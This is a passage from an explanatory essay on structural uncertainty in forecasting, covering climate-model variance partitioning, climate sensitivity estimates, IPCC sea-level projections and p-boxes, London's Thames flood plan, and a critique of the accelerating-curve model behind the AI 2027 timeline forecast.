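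They fitted a smooth curve to each model's temperature record and treated the wiggles around it as natural variability. The variance among the models' smooth curves, under the same emissions, gave the model uncertainty. The variance among the scenarios, after averaging over the models, gave the scenario uncertainty. The total is then

T = M + I + S

where M, I and S are the variances due to models, internal (natural) variability and scenarios, and the share of the models is M/T. The sum is an approximation, since a model that warms more also spreads the scenarios further apart, but a more exact calculation gives similar results.

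For the next decade, natural variability made up 40–60% of the variance in most regions. By the fourth decade, differences between models were the largest source almost everywhere. By the ninth, the choice of scenario dominated in much of the world, though not near the poles, where the models differ most. For the global average, the uncertainty was smallest, relative to the expected warming, about 40 years ahead, because by then the warming is large compared with natural fluctuations and the scenarios have not yet moved far apart.

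Lehner and colleagues repeated the analysis with 28 CMIP5 models and 21 CMIP6 models. They averaged the shares for local temperature over the globe.

| Source of variance | 2015–2024 | 2045–2054 | 2085–2094 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMIP5: models | 14% | 26% | 24% |
| CMIP5: scenarios | 31% | 65% | 74% |
| CMIP5: natural variability | 55% | 9% | 2% |
| CMIP6: models | 40% | 65% | 45% |
| CMIP6: scenarios | 2% | 26% | 54% |
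| CMIP6: natural variability | 58% | 9% | 1% |

Differences between models accounted for 26% of the uncertainty in mid-century projections in CMIP5 and 65% in CMIP6, a later round of the same project. One reason is that CMIP6 included models with higher sensitivities. The other is that the scenarios start on different dates. The CMIP5 scenarios begin to differ after 2005 and the CMIP6 scenarios only after 2014, so the older ones had nine more years to diverge. Each percentage describes a particular collection of models and scenarios, so it is a mistake to quote "65% model uncertainty" as a fact about climate science.

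The scenarios also have no probabilities, so the share of uncertainty attributed to them depends on how extreme a set the organisers picked. Hawkins and Sutton's original graph drew the uncertainty around an average of all the scenarios. Lehner and colleagues redrew it because critics objected that the average looked like a best estimate.

The team also tested the older curve-fitting method, using seven models that research groups had run 16 to 100 times each from slightly different starting conditions. Averaging many runs of one model cancels the natural variability and leaves the model's response to greenhouse gases. The team applied the older method to runs of a single model as if each run came from a different model. Because all the runs came from the same model, any model uncertainty in the result was an error. The method was reliable for global temperature, where the error peaked at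 about 10% of the total uncertainty around 2020 and was below 5% by 2040. It was much less reliable for small regions. For the British Isles the error could reach 50%, because a single curve can't separate a slow natural swing from a trend.

### Why the models are not a random sample

*On the appropriate and inappropriate uses of probability distributions in climate projections*, by Katzav, Thompson and colleagues, calls the CMIP multi-model ensemble an "ensemble of opportunity", a collection of whatever models happened to be available. Each model is somebody's best guess, so the models cluster in the middle and seldom cover the extremes. If a tenth of them are above 5°C, it therefore doesn't follow that the chance of more than 5°C is 10%. That inference would be reasonable if the models were random, independent draws from all the plausible ones.

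Climate models also share errors. Modelling groups borrow code from one another, test their models on the same observations and read the same papers. The Met Office model that Stainforth's volunteers ran has the same atmosphere as HadCM3, another Met Office model, and differs mainly in its ocean. Treating the two models' results on cloud behaviour as independent would therefore count the same evidence twice.

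A standard formula gives the cost of such overlap. If the errors of n models have the same variance and each pair has a correlation of ρ, their average is only as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent models. With 28 models and an invented correlation of 0.3, that comes to 3.1. A thousand models would get it only to 3.3, so adding more models of the same kind hardly helps.

Errors that models share can also bias the whole ensemble. *Observational constraints from global ice-phase fraction indicate moderate climate sensitivity* (Zhou, Dou and colleagues, 2026) compares CMIP6 models with satellite measurements of how much of the water in clouds is ice. On average, the models had too little ice over more than 63% of the globe. As the climate warms, ice in clouds is replaced by liquid, which makes the clouds denser and more reflective and so slows the warming. Models that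 start with too little ice underestimate this effect. It averaged −0.18 watts per square metre per degree across eight models, and constraining it with the satellite data changed the estimate to −0.43. Averaging the models could not have removed the error, because most of them erred in the same direction.

Models can also omit an entire process. Hawkins and Sutton acknowledged that their estimate of model uncertainty left out the carbon cycle's response to warming, which may cause land and sea to absorb less of the carbon people emit. When all the models omit a process, their agreement is not evidence that the process is unimportant.

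The Fifth Report dealt with this by judgement. Its temperature projections took the range that covered 90% of the models and called it only "likely", the same kind of downgrade that it gave the estimate of past warming. But Katzav and colleagues point out that researchers who study floods or crops usually take their inputs from inside the models' range. The IPCC's warning that the true value could well be outside that range therefore doesn't reach the people who plan flood defences.

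Analysts can instead weight the models by how well they reproduce the past. Lehner and colleagues give model m the weight

w = 1 / (x_obs + |x_m − x_obs|)

where x_obs is the observed warming trend from 1981 to 2014 and x_m is the model's. A model that warmed twice as fast as the real world gets half the weight of a perfect match. This narrowed the CMIP6 projections and brought them closer to CMIP5. The choice of formula is still a judgement, since squaring the weights would cut the too-fast model to a quarter, and Lehner and colleagues leave open how severe the weighting should be. A process that every model omits, and that has hardly mattered since 1981, would also get past this test.

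### How the assessed range narrowed

In 1979 a panel of the US National Research Council, led by the meteorologist Jule Charney, estimated climate sensitivity at 1.5–4.5°C and gave no probability for that range. The Fifth Report gave the same range in 2013 and called it "likely", so 34 years of research had attached a probability to the range without narrowing it. The report gave no best estimate because different lines of evidence supported different values within the range.

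One cause of such disagreement is structural. The simple energy equation assumes that λ is the same for the warming so far as for the warming to come. Many researchers now think that the oceans have warmed in a pattern that temporarily strengthens the planet's cooling response. They add a term for this "pattern effect":

ΔN = (λ − Δλ)ΔT + ΔF

Marvel and Webb show how much the pattern effect changes the sensitivity inferred from the same historical measurements. Without it, the most likely λ is −1.53, which corresponds to a sensitivity of 2.6°C. With a pattern effect of about 0.5, the most likely λ is −1.0, which corresponds to 4.0°C. They warn that 0.5 may be too high because it comes from the dataset that gives the largest pattern effect.

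The biggest change came from *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* (Sherwood, Webb and colleagues, 2020), which used three lines of evidence: the physics of individual feedbacks, the warming since the nineteenth century, and past climates such as the last ice age. It did not use the spread of climate models as a guide to sensitivity, because that spread doesn't cover everything scientists know or doubt about feedbacks and isn't independent of the historical record. It did use models to help work out what each line of evidence should look like for a given sensitivity.

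The team combined the three lines of evidence using Bayes' rule. For each value of λ, they took a prior, the probability they gave that value before seeing the evidence, and multiplied it by the probability of each line of evidence if that value were true. Multiplying the lines' probabilities together is valid only if the lines are independent for a given value of λ. The team judged that they largely were, but acknowledged that an error in the climate models could affect all three.

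This baseline calculation gave a 66% range of 2.6–3.9°C. The team then changed its assumptions, including the prior and the allowance for errors that are hard to quantify, and found that the 66% range stayed within 2.3–4.5°C. This wider range therefore contains at least 66% of the probability under every set of assumptions tested. It is 2.2°C wide, compared with 1.3°C for the baseline, and readers can see from the difference how much of the precision depends on the team's choices.

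Sherwood and colleagues also described what would have to be true for the sensitivity to be very low or very high. A value below 2°C is hard to reconcile with any of the three lines of evidence. The strongest evidence against values above 4.5°C is how much the planet cooled in the last ice age. A reader who distrusts the statistics can still judge these accounts, and can see that the case against high values depends more on a single line of evidence than the case against low values does.

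The Sixth Report followed in 2021 with a best estimate of 3°C and a likely range of 2.5–4.0°C, half as wide as the Fifth Report's. Its chapter on sensitivity cited the 2020 assessment more than twenty times, according to a count repeated in Karlsen (2023). The report assigned high confidence to the lower end of the very likely range, 2°C, and medium confidence to the upper end, 5°C. Marvel and Webb explain that not every line of evidence supported the same upper bound.

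| Source | 66% or "likely" range | 90% or "very likely" range |
|---|---|---|
| Charney's panel, 1979 | 1.5–4.5°C, without a probability | None |
| Fifth Report, 2013 | 1.5–4.5°C | None, but "very unlikely" above 6°C |
| Sherwood and colleagues, baseline | 2.6–3.9°C | 2.3–4.7°C |
| Sherwood and colleagues, with changed assumptions | 2.3–4.5°C | 2.0–5.7°C |
| Sixth Report, 2021 | 2.5–4.0°C | 2.0–5.0°C |

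Some summaries of the 2020 assessment give a slightly different range. The ARC Centre of Excellence for Climate Extremes' *Temperature and CO2 briefing note*, for example, gives 2.6–4.1°C, which is the range for full equilibrium. The headline range is for "effective" sensitivity, which researchers estimate from the first 150 years after a sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide. Effective sensitivity matters more for this century.

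The spread of sensitivities across models widened while the assessed range narrowed. Some CMIP6 models had sensitivities above 5°C, and several of these "hot" models simulated faster warming since 1981 than was observed. Across CMIP6 models, the warming trend for 1981–2014 has a correlation of 0.79 with the trend for the whole century, so a model that overshot past warming probably overshoots future warming too. For its global temperature projections, the Sixth Report therefore combined the models with observed warming and its own assessment of sensitivity, instead of using the raw spread. A simple average of the CMIP6 runs gives more warming than the IPCC projects.

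### Challenges and revisions since 2025

In 2025 a working group hired by the US Department of Energy criticised the central estimate. In reply, the blog post *The DOE Challenge to Sherwood's ECS Estimate* (2025) argues that properly accounting for the causes of the warming so far still gives a value near 3°C.

Zhou and colleagues' cloud-ice result is a more specific revision. Putting their corrected feedback into the Bayesian calculation moved the likely range from 2.6–4.0°C to 2.5–3.7°C and the median from 3.2°C to 3.0°C. Two other satellite datasets gave 2.4–3.6°C and 2.4–3.7°C. The correction relies on a strong correlation (−0.93) between cloud ice and feedback across only eight models. The team left out each model in turn to check that no single one was responsible for the correlation. That check can't detect a fault that all eight share, so the correlation could come partly from shared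 code. All three revised ranges are inside the 2.3–4.5°C that Sherwood and colleagues had published as their wider range six years earlier.

Marvel and Webb, who both worked on the 2020 assessment, question how it combined the evidence. They start with the last ice age, using the simple energy equation throughout. The assessment took the ice-age cooling to be about 5°C, which on its own gives a 5–95% range of 1.2–3.7°C for the sensitivity. Another 2020 study, led by Jessica Tierney, put the cooling at 6.1°C and also estimated its causes differently. Its figures give 2.6–4.7°C.

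Changing the equation while keeping the evidence also moves the answer. Feedbacks may have been different in a colder world, and Marvel and Webb allow for that with one more term:

0 = ΔF + λΔT + (α/2)ΔT²

With a cooling of 5°C and a forcing of −8.43 watts per square metre, setting α to zero gives a λ of −1.69 and a sensitivity of 2.4°C. Setting α to 0.1, the central value in the 2020 assessment, gives a λ of −1.44 and a sensitivity of 2.8°C.

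Multiplying lines of evidence can also hide a conflict between them. Suppose one line gives a sensitivity of 2°C and another gives 4°C, both as bell curves with a standard deviation of 0.5°C. Their product is a bell curve centered on 3°C with a standard deviation of 0.35°C, exactly as narrow as if both lines had given 3°C. Yet each line on its own makes 3°C rather unlikely, so it would be sensible to ask whether both are measuring the same thing. Marvel and Webb call this the "Twin Peaks" problem.

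They propose that the organisers of an assessment list the candidate equations in advance, give each a prior probability, and average the results with weights that reflect how well each equation fits the evidence. But the evidence may leave the weights close to the prior probabilities. On the 2020 assessment's evidence, the equation with the extra ice-age term fits 1.33 times as well as the one without it, so equal prior probabilities become weights of 57% and 43%. On the Tierney evidence the ratio is 0.93, and the weights become 48% and 52%.

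Katzav and colleagues prefer not to average when the evidence supports incompatible models. They argue that a single curve then implies more precision than anyone has, and that scientists should instead describe which outcomes are possible. For climate sensitivity this seems too strict, because several lines of evidence count against values below 2°C, and a list of possibilities would not show that those values are less likely. Publishing a baseline with a wider range beside it keeps the probabilities without requiring anyone to weight each equation. However, the team still has to decide which alternative assumptions are plausible enough to test, and the wider range doesn't account for any that nobody thought of.

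## Sea-level rise: publishing projections at two levels of confidence

When Sherwood's team changed its assumptions, its estimates of climate sensitivity stayed fairly close together. Projections of sea-level rise vary more widely because researchers disagree about whether some mechanisms of ice-sheet collapse occur at all. By 2300, projections that include the most extreme of these mechanisms differ by several metres from those that leave it out. In its Sixth Assessment Report, the IPCC (2021) therefore published two sets of projections for the same emissions. One includes only the processes that it could project with at least medium confidence, and the other adds the disputed ones.

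### Two ways for an ice sheet to collapse

Warming raises sea level by expanding seawater and melting ice on land. The biggest disagreement is about West Antarctica, where most of the ice sheet rests on ground below sea level. Floating ice shelves along the coast hold back the ice behind them. If those shelves break up, two processes could speed up ice loss.

Marine ice sheet instability can occur where the ground under the ice slopes downwards inland. The grounding line is where the ice lifts off the ground and begins to float. As this line retreats down the slope, it reaches thicker ice, which flows into the sea faster and causes more retreat. This continues until the ground slopes upwards again, unless ice shelves hold the ice back.

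Marine ice cliff instability is more speculative. When an ice shelf collapses, it may leave a cliff too tall to support its own weight. The cliff breaks off and exposes another behind it, so the ice sheet retreats very quickly. To represent this process, the IPCC relied on a single Antarctic model, built by Robert DeConto and colleagues.

Field evidence for ice cliff collapse was limited when the IPCC assessed it in 2021. In Antarctica, only Crane Glacier had retreated in a way consistent with cliff collapse, after the Larsen B ice shelf broke up. In Greenland, steep cliffs often turned into short floating tongues instead of collapsing. Theoretical work also suggested that cliffs fail only if the shelf in front of them disappears very fast. The IPCC had medium confidence in simulations of ice sheet instability, but low confidence in projections of the melting and shelf collapse that would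 set it off. For ice cliffs, it had low confidence in both the mechanism and the trigger.

This uncertainty is structural because a model without cliff collapse won't produce it at any parameter setting, even in thousands of runs like those on the home computers of Stainforth's volunteers. Models also differ in their equations for more ordinary processes, such as how ice slides over the ground. When researchers removed every Antarctic ice shelf from a group of models and stopped the shelves from growing back, the sea rose by 2 to 10 metres over 500 years, and much of that spread came from the sliding equation.

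Even without ice cliffs, the 95th percentiles from LARMIP-2 were two to three times as high as those from ISMIP6, the other main comparison of Antarctic models. To find out why, the IPCC team recalculated the LARMIP-2 results with only the 13 ice-sheet models common to both. This roughly halved the gap between the medians but had little effect on the upper end. The parameter for how strongly melting under the ice shelves responds to ocean temperature mattered more. Here the team could partly separate the effect of model choice from that of parameter values, which was impossible for CMIP as a whole.

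### From a caveat to a second set of numbers

The IPCC's first three reports left rapid ice loss out of their sea-level tables and described a large Antarctic contribution this century as unlikely. New observations then showed changes that the ice-sheet models couldn't explain. In its Fourth Report, in 2007, the IPCC therefore gave the range of model results without a likelihood and warned that the range left out rapid changes in ice flow. *Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users* (Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2023) recounts that some people called this courageous, while others expected confusion over what the numbers covered.

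The Fifth Report went back to likely ranges in 2013, with the caveat that a collapse of the Antarctic ice resting below sea level could add up to several tenths of a metre. Kopp and colleagues checked five regional assessments that used these numbers and had no IPCC author on the team. The IPCC's sea-level authors had meant "likely" as a probability of about 66%. All five teams misread it, four as 90% and one as 66–100%. Four teams considered extra ice loss from Antarctica, but only one of them cited the IPCC's caveat as the reason.

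Kopp and most of the co-authors had worked on the sea-level chapter of the Sixth Report, where they tried to prevent this by putting the disputed processes into the main tables and graphs. The table below gives the results for SSP5-8.5, a pathway with very high emissions, in metres above the 1995–2014 average. Each range runs from the 17th to the 83rd percentile, except the final entry for 2300, which combines several methods.

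| Method | 2100 | 2150 | 2300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-confidence processes only | 0.63–1.01 | 0.98–1.88 | None |
| Experts' judgement of the ice sheets | 0.70–1.60 | 1.22–2.94 | 2.4–6.3 |
| Antarctic model with cliff collapse | 0.82–1.19 | 2.57–4.82 | 9.5–16.2 |
| Published low-confidence range | 0.63–1.60 | 0.98–4.82 | 1.7–6.8, or up to 16 with cliff collapse |

The expert row comes from a study that asked ice specialists for probabilities and combined their answers by a formal procedure. That study alone sets the upper end of the low-confidence range in 2100, and the cliff model alone sets it in 2150. The range could change a lot with the next study because it depends so heavily on one at a time. The IPCC had low confidence in every method for 2300, so it gave no medium-confidence range for that year.

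The IPCC used "likely" only for the medium-confidence ranges. On the main graph for policymakers, a dashed line marks the 83rd percentile of the low-confidence projections. The IPCC labels this line a "low-likelihood, high-impact storyline", a description of how several things could go wrong together. Here "low-likelihood" can also mean that nobody knows the probability, which a reader would probably not guess from the label.

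The disagreement almost disappears if emissions are low. Under SSP1-2.6, a pathway that keeps warming to about 2°C, the medium-confidence range for 2100 is 0.32–0.62 metres and the cliff model gives 0.35–0.48. Governments can therefore reduce this structural uncertainty by cutting emissions, even without knowing which model is right. The IPCC had too few studies to make low-confidence projections for emissions between these two pathways, which is where current policies lead.

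### What one merged curve would hide

The IPCC could have pooled the methods instead. To illustrate, we can fit one bell-shaped curve to each of the first three rows of the table for 2100, with separate widths above and below the published median.

| Weights | 17th percentile | Median | 83rd percentile | Chance of more than 1.6 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on medium-confidence processes, 10% on each of the others | 0.64 m | 0.81 m | 1.07 m | 2% |
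| One third each | 0.69 m | 0.93 m | 1.23 m | 6% |

Either curve would look ordinary, with one main hump and a long upper tail, but changing the weights triples the chance of a rise of more than 1.6 metres. Almost all of that chance comes from the expert study. Someone designing a flood barrier for a 5% risk would accept 1.6 metres under one set of weights and reject it under the other. Publishing either curve would also go against the IPCC's 2010 instructions, which reserve full distributions for findings with high or very high confidence.

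For 2300 the merged curve has two humps. Suppose one curve excludes cliff collapse and uses the IPCC's own assessment of the ice sheets, which gives 2.2–5.9 metres, and the other uses the cliff model, which gives 9.5–16.2 metres. With 40% of the weight on cliff collapse, the lower curve holds 60% of the total probability, so the merged median is at that curve's 83rd percentile (50/60), or about 5.9 metres. With 60% on cliff collapse, the lower curve holds only 40%, and the other 10% needed to reach the median comes from the upper curve. The median is then at the upper curve's 17th percentile (10/60), or about 9.5 metres. With equal weights, the median falls between the two ranges, at a level that neither method makes likely.

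### Reading a probability box

Kopp and colleagues use "ambiguity" to mean that reasonable analysts get different probability distributions from the same facts and can't agree on how to weight them. A probability box, or p-box, displays all of those distributions without weights. An analyst draws each distribution as a cumulative curve, and the box is the area between the lowest and highest curves. The box is wider where the choice of method makes more difference.

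Here is a small invented example for a harbour, with three forecasts of sea-level rise by 2100.

| Chance that the rise is at most | Forecast A | Forecast B | Forecast C | Box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 30% | 20% | 10% | 10–30% |
| 1.0 m | 90% | 75% | 50% | 50–90% |
| 1.5 m | 99% | 95% | 80% | 80–99% |

The chance of a rise above 1 metre is 100% minus the value in the middle row. The lower probability is 100 − 90 = 10%, from forecast A, and the upper probability is 100 − 50 = 50%, from forecast C. Pooling the forecasts with equal weights would give 28% and hide the disagreement.

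The box loses some information. The three forecasts put the chance of a rise between 0.5 and 1 metre at 60%, 55% and 40%. Someone who has only the box must allow for any curve that fits inside it, including ones that nobody proposed, so the chance could be anywhere from 20% (50 − 30) to 80% (90 − 10). It is therefore better to publish the separate curves as well, as the IPCC did.

The IPCC used the same method to get its likely ranges. For the medium-confidence box, it made one sea-level curve with ISMIP6 and another with LARMIP-2, then took the lower of the two 17th percentiles and the higher of the two 83rd percentiles. Each curve has 66% of its probability between its own 17th and 83rd percentiles, so the combined range contains at least 66% of each curve's probability. The range therefore meets the IPCC's definition of "likely" without the judgement-based downgrade that the Fifth Report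 needed.

The IPCC's confidence labels can still mislead. Here they grade how well scientists understand the processes behind each projection, not the chance that the range contains the true value. The low-confidence range for 2100, 0.63–1.60 metres, contains the whole medium-confidence range, 0.63–1.01 metres, so the true value is at least as likely to fall in the wider range. A reader who takes the labels as probabilities will wrongly think the narrower range is more likely to be right. In the scheme of Helgeson, Bradley and Hill, by contrast, widening a range raises confidence.

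### The case against full probability curves

Katzav and colleagues would object even to a single curve in the box. They accept a probability curve for the future climate only if forecasters have tested the method repeatedly against new data, or if extremely well-confirmed theory shows how large its errors can be. Weather forecasts meet the first condition because forecasters can compare thousands of predictions with what happened. Projections for 2100 can't be tested this way in time to be useful, and climate theory is too incomplete to meet the second condition.

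Katzav and colleagues don't think expert judgement can fill the gap. Experts who lack both tests don't know the full set of possible outcomes, so they can't sensibly divide 100% probability among them. Any curve they draw will contain limits and weights they know are arbitrary. Katzav and colleagues suggest asking whether the experts believe the curve after reading its caveats. If they don't, the curve doesn't represent their uncertainty.

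Their criticism also applies to the IPCC's confidence grades, because "medium confidence" suggests that someone has measured the curve's reliability. They also doubt that a set of curves solves the problem, since the true uncertainty can extend beyond the box.

Katzav and colleagues prefer possibility theory, which gives each outcome a number from 0 (impossible) to 1 (fully possible). These numbers don't have to add up to 1, and the possibility of "either A or B" is the larger of the two numbers, not their sum. Gonéri Le Cozannet and colleagues applied this to the Fifth Report's likely range of 0.52–0.98 metres. They treated every value inside the range as fully possible and gave lower numbers to values outside it, out to the most extreme published estimates. Katzav and colleagues would say that scientists don't yet know whether to take seriously the possibility of a rise of more than a metre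 from Antarctica alone. They think giving it a low probability would hide this.

Without a justified curve, planners can work with descriptions of extreme but coherent futures, like the IPCC's storyline. Katzav and colleagues also offer a second-best option for those who insist on a curve, which is to draw on the full diversity of expert opinion and warn that the result is unreliable to an unknown degree.

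The objection is that planners need numbers. Standard cost-benefit analysis multiplies each possible loss by its probability, so it needs a single probability distribution, and a degree of possibility can't replace a probability. Katzav and colleagues answer that possibility theory has its own decision rules and that convenience doesn't justify a misleading number.

The precision a planner needs depends on the decision. Suppose a wall at the invented harbour would prevent £100 million of damage if the sea rose by more than 1 metre, and would otherwise do nothing. The chance of that rise is 10–50% across the three forecasts, so the expected saving is £10–50 million. A £5 million wall is worth building under all three forecasts, and a £60 million wall isn't worth building under any of them. The planner has to choose among the forecasts only if the wall costs between £10 million and £50 million.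 Averaging them would give a cut-off of £28 million, but the decision would then depend on the choice to weight them equally.

The box works better than either alternative in this example. A single curve would hide the fact that the £5 million wall is a safe choice whichever forecast is right, and a list of possible outcomes couldn't show this. But Katzav and colleagues are right that the 10% and 50% are the limits of three existing forecasts, not of what could happen.

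Public authorities have simplified the numbers more crudely. California's 2018 guidance told planners to use the 83rd percentile where they could tolerate some risk, and an extreme scenario with no assigned probability where they could tolerate almost none. That scenario drew on a 2017 US government estimate that the highest plausible rise this century was 2.5 metres. In 2022, after the Sixth Report, the US government cut its highest scenario to 2 metres, so even a deliberately cautious upper limit changed by half a metre in five years.

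### London's flood defences

California named its extreme scenario, H++, after a British one. The UK's 2009 climate assessment recommended physically plausible high-end scenarios for contingency planning and for deciding what to monitor. Thames Estuary 2100, the plan for protecting London and the estuary from tidal floods, applies this approach by preparing for a range of climates, including severe ones, without immediately building for the worst.

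The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) explains that the 2012 plan contains several "pathways", or sequences of works, and rules for switching between them. The agency checks ten indicators every five years, including sea level, the condition of the defences and the number of people at risk, and revises the whole plan every ten years. The height of each upgrade is fixed, but its date can change. The agency brings the next works forward if the sea rises faster than expected, and can delay them if the rise is slower. If projections change greatly, it can switch to another pathway.

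One of the limits concerns the Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates across the river. The agency closes it when a high tide would otherwise overflow the walls upstream. It wants no more than 50 closures a year on average, because frequent closures wear out the gates, obstruct ships and leave less time for maintenance. As the sea rises, the agency will have to raise the upstream walls to stay within that limit. When it must do so depends on when the sea reaches a certain level, much as an AI timeline forecast estimates when AI will reach a certain level of capability.

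The IPCC also projected when sea-level rise would reach a given height. Under very high emissions, the global average is likely to pass 1 metre between about 2100 and 2150 if only medium-confidence processes are included. If low-confidence processes are added, that could happen by about 2080. The sea will eventually pass that level in any case, so the projections differ over when.

The first full review of the plan began with the 2021 monitoring report. It found that the sea at Southend, near the mouth of the estuary, rose by an average of 1.4 millimetres a year between 1911 and 2018, but by 3.6 millimetres a year between 1990 and 2018. The Environment Agency chose to plan with the highest projections in the UK's 2018 set, which reach up to 1.15 metres by 2100 according to the University of Southampton's *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over decade* (2021). The agency's *Major updates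 to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* lists the new deadlines.

| Step | 2012 plan | After the review |
|---|---|---|
| Raise defences downstream of the Barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise defences upstream of the Barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
| Choose how to upgrade or replace the Barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have the chosen option working | 2070 | 2070 |

The review also reopened the choice of what to do about the Barrier. In the original 2012 plan, the best options were to upgrade it or build a new one at Long Reach. By 2023 the costs and benefits of these two options were much closer to those of the alternatives, so the agency kept every option open, including flood storage and a barrier further downstream. It could act on this finding because it had not committed to one design in 2012.

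Flexibility is limited, though, because a barrier takes decades to plan and build. To allow enough time, the agency moved the decision ten years earlier, which leaves it with ten fewer years of observations to base the decision on. The 1.15-metre scenario is slightly above the top of the IPCC's medium-confidence range for 2100 but well below the top of the low-confidence range, which is 1.6 metres. The comparison is rough because local and global sea levels differ. A barrier that opens in 2070 may still be in use in 2150, when the low-confidence range reaches 4.8 metres.

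London may have to choose its barrier before better evidence on the ice arrives. The IPCC recommends watching Thwaites Glacier in West Antarctica for early signs of collapse. At the rate of retreat that researchers measured in 2019, the glacier would take about 30 years to reach deeper ground, where it could become unstable. That would be around 2050, ten years after London has to choose.

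## The AI 2027 and AI Futures models: when the shape of the curve drives the date

Unlike the IPCC, which kept its competing sea-level projections separate, an influential early AI timeline forecast pooled its competing models. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, estimated when developers could afford enough computing power to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody knew how much computing power this would take, so Cotra used six estimates, or anchors, most of them based on biology.

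| Anchor | Computing that the training would need | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What a human brain does between birth and adulthood | 5% |
| Short-horizon network | Training a brain-sized network on tasks that take seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Medium-horizon network | The same, on tasks that take hours or days | 30% |
| Long-horizon network | The same, on tasks that take months or years | 15% |
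| Genome | Training a network with about as much information as the human genome | 10% |
| Evolution | What all animal brains did over the course of evolution | 10% |

The remaining 10% allowed for the chance that none of these amounts would be enough. For each year, Cotra worked out how much computing a developer could afford, given falling prices, better algorithms and growing budgets. This gave a curve for each anchor, and combining the curves with these weights gave a median of around 2050. In 2022 Cotra moved the median to about 2040.

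The lifetime anchor starts from about 10²⁴ calculations and the evolution anchor from about 10⁴¹, a gap of 56 doublings. No experiment at the time could show which was closer to the truth, so Cotra set the weights by judgement. Cotra published the weights with the separate curves, and readers who disagreed could substitute their own.

### The simulation behind AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI systems automate AI research during 2027. A simulation supported the story's dates by estimating the arrival date of a "superhuman coder", an AI that does an AI researcher's coding 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person.

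The simpler of the simulation's two versions started from METR's time horizon at 80% success, which was then 15 minutes. Eli Lifland put the horizon that a superhuman coder would need at ten years of human work, and Nikola Jurkovic put it at a month and a half. For the current doubling time, both forecasters used a range centred on 4.5 months, with 80% of the probability between 2.5 and 9 months.

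Each run drew a value for every uncertain parameter and then a shape for the trend. In about 40% of runs, the horizon doubled at a steady pace. In another 40%, each doubling took 10% less time than the last, and in most of the rest, growth slowed. A second calculation then sped up progress in every run, because the forecasters expected AI to help with AI research. On the first simulated day, developers made 1.1 days' worth of progress, and the figure rose later, so even the "steady" runs accelerated. The arrival dates from all the runs formed the published curve.

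That curve is a pooled distribution. The drawn values represent parameter uncertainty, and the split between shapes represents structural uncertainty.

### A curve that reaches infinity on a fixed date

The forecasters published their code but hardly any equations. The blogger and computational physicist titotal (2025) worked the equations out in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. titotal's main complaint was that the accelerating curve determines much of the forecast in advance.

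The curve has the same form as model B in the invented example. If the first doubling takes T₀ and each later one is shorter by a fraction α, n doublings take

t = T₀ × (1 − (1 − α)ⁿ) / α

However large n becomes, t stays below T₀/α. With a T₀ of 4.5 months and an α of 10%, every possible horizon arrives within 45 months. Rearranged to give the horizon H at time t, the equation is

H = H₀ × (1 − αt/T₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α))

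where H₀ is the starting horizon. At 45 months the bracket reaches zero and the horizon becomes infinite. Beyond that date the formula stops making sense. titotal asked it for the horizon in 2030 and got −2542 − 11372i, a complex number.

The table applies the formula to the forecasters' two targets and to an unrealistically low starting point. It leaves out the extra speed-up from AI research and uses a working year of 2,000 hours.

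| Starting horizon and target | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes to 1.5 months | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes to 10 years | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds to 10 years | 234 months | 45 months |

Lifland's target is 80 times Jurkovic's, which delays arrival by 28 months under steady doubling but by only 8 under the accelerating curve. Starting 60 billion times lower adds more than 13 years under steady doubling and 8 months under the accelerating curve. The date on the accelerating curve therefore depends mainly on T₀ and α, and much less on today's measurements or the definition of the milestone. An α of 5% would put the limit at 90 months and an α of 15% at 30, yet the forecasters fixed α at 10% in every run and gave little reason for this choice.

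A Reddit user tested this on the full simulation by starting it at 15 nanoseconds. The median arrival date moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still mid-2026. The data therefore affected the overall forecast through the runs with other curve shapes, but barely moved the peak, which is what people notice first on a graph.

Past measurements couldn't determine the curve's shape. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's 11 data points, and both fitted about equally well. The AI 2027-type curve, with an α of 8.4%, reaches infinity before 2030. The other, whose growth rate rises more gently, gives a horizon of a few months in 2030. titotal then drew six curves that someone could defend with a plausible story, without endorsing any of them.

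| Curve for the 80% horizon | Reaches 1.5 months | Reaches 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% shorter | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's accelerating curve | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| Steady doubling at the 2024–2025 pace | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Gently rising growth rate | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| Steady doubling at the long-run pace | 2031 | 2035 |
| S-curve that levels off at 10 hours | Never | Never |

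The top two have already missed. By November 2026 the 50% horizon was about one work week, and titotal's rough ratio of four to one would put the 80% horizon at about 10 hours. Doubling every 3.5 months, the pace of 2024–2025, would have taken the 80% horizon from 15 minutes to about 13 hours in the 20 months since the forecast, while doubling every seven months would have taken it to less than 2 hours. The faster steady curve has so far done much better than the slower one, but titotal's S-curve also levels off at 10 hours.

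titotal found problems in the other parts too. Run backwards, the equation for AI's help with research implied that progress in 2025 was about 66% faster than in 2022, while Jurkovic's own estimate was 3–30%. The authors preferred a second version of the simulation, which began with a forecast of when AI would match the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Their write-up showed a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, but the code used dates that the forecasters had chosen themselves. Lifland said that the fit had "informed" those choices.

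### The authors' reply

Lifland, writing for himself and his co-author Daniel Kokotajlo, accepted several of the corrections. They paid titotal a $500 bounty and withdrew one argument for acceleration. They also agreed to fix a widely shared graph, because its curve didn't match typical runs of the model.

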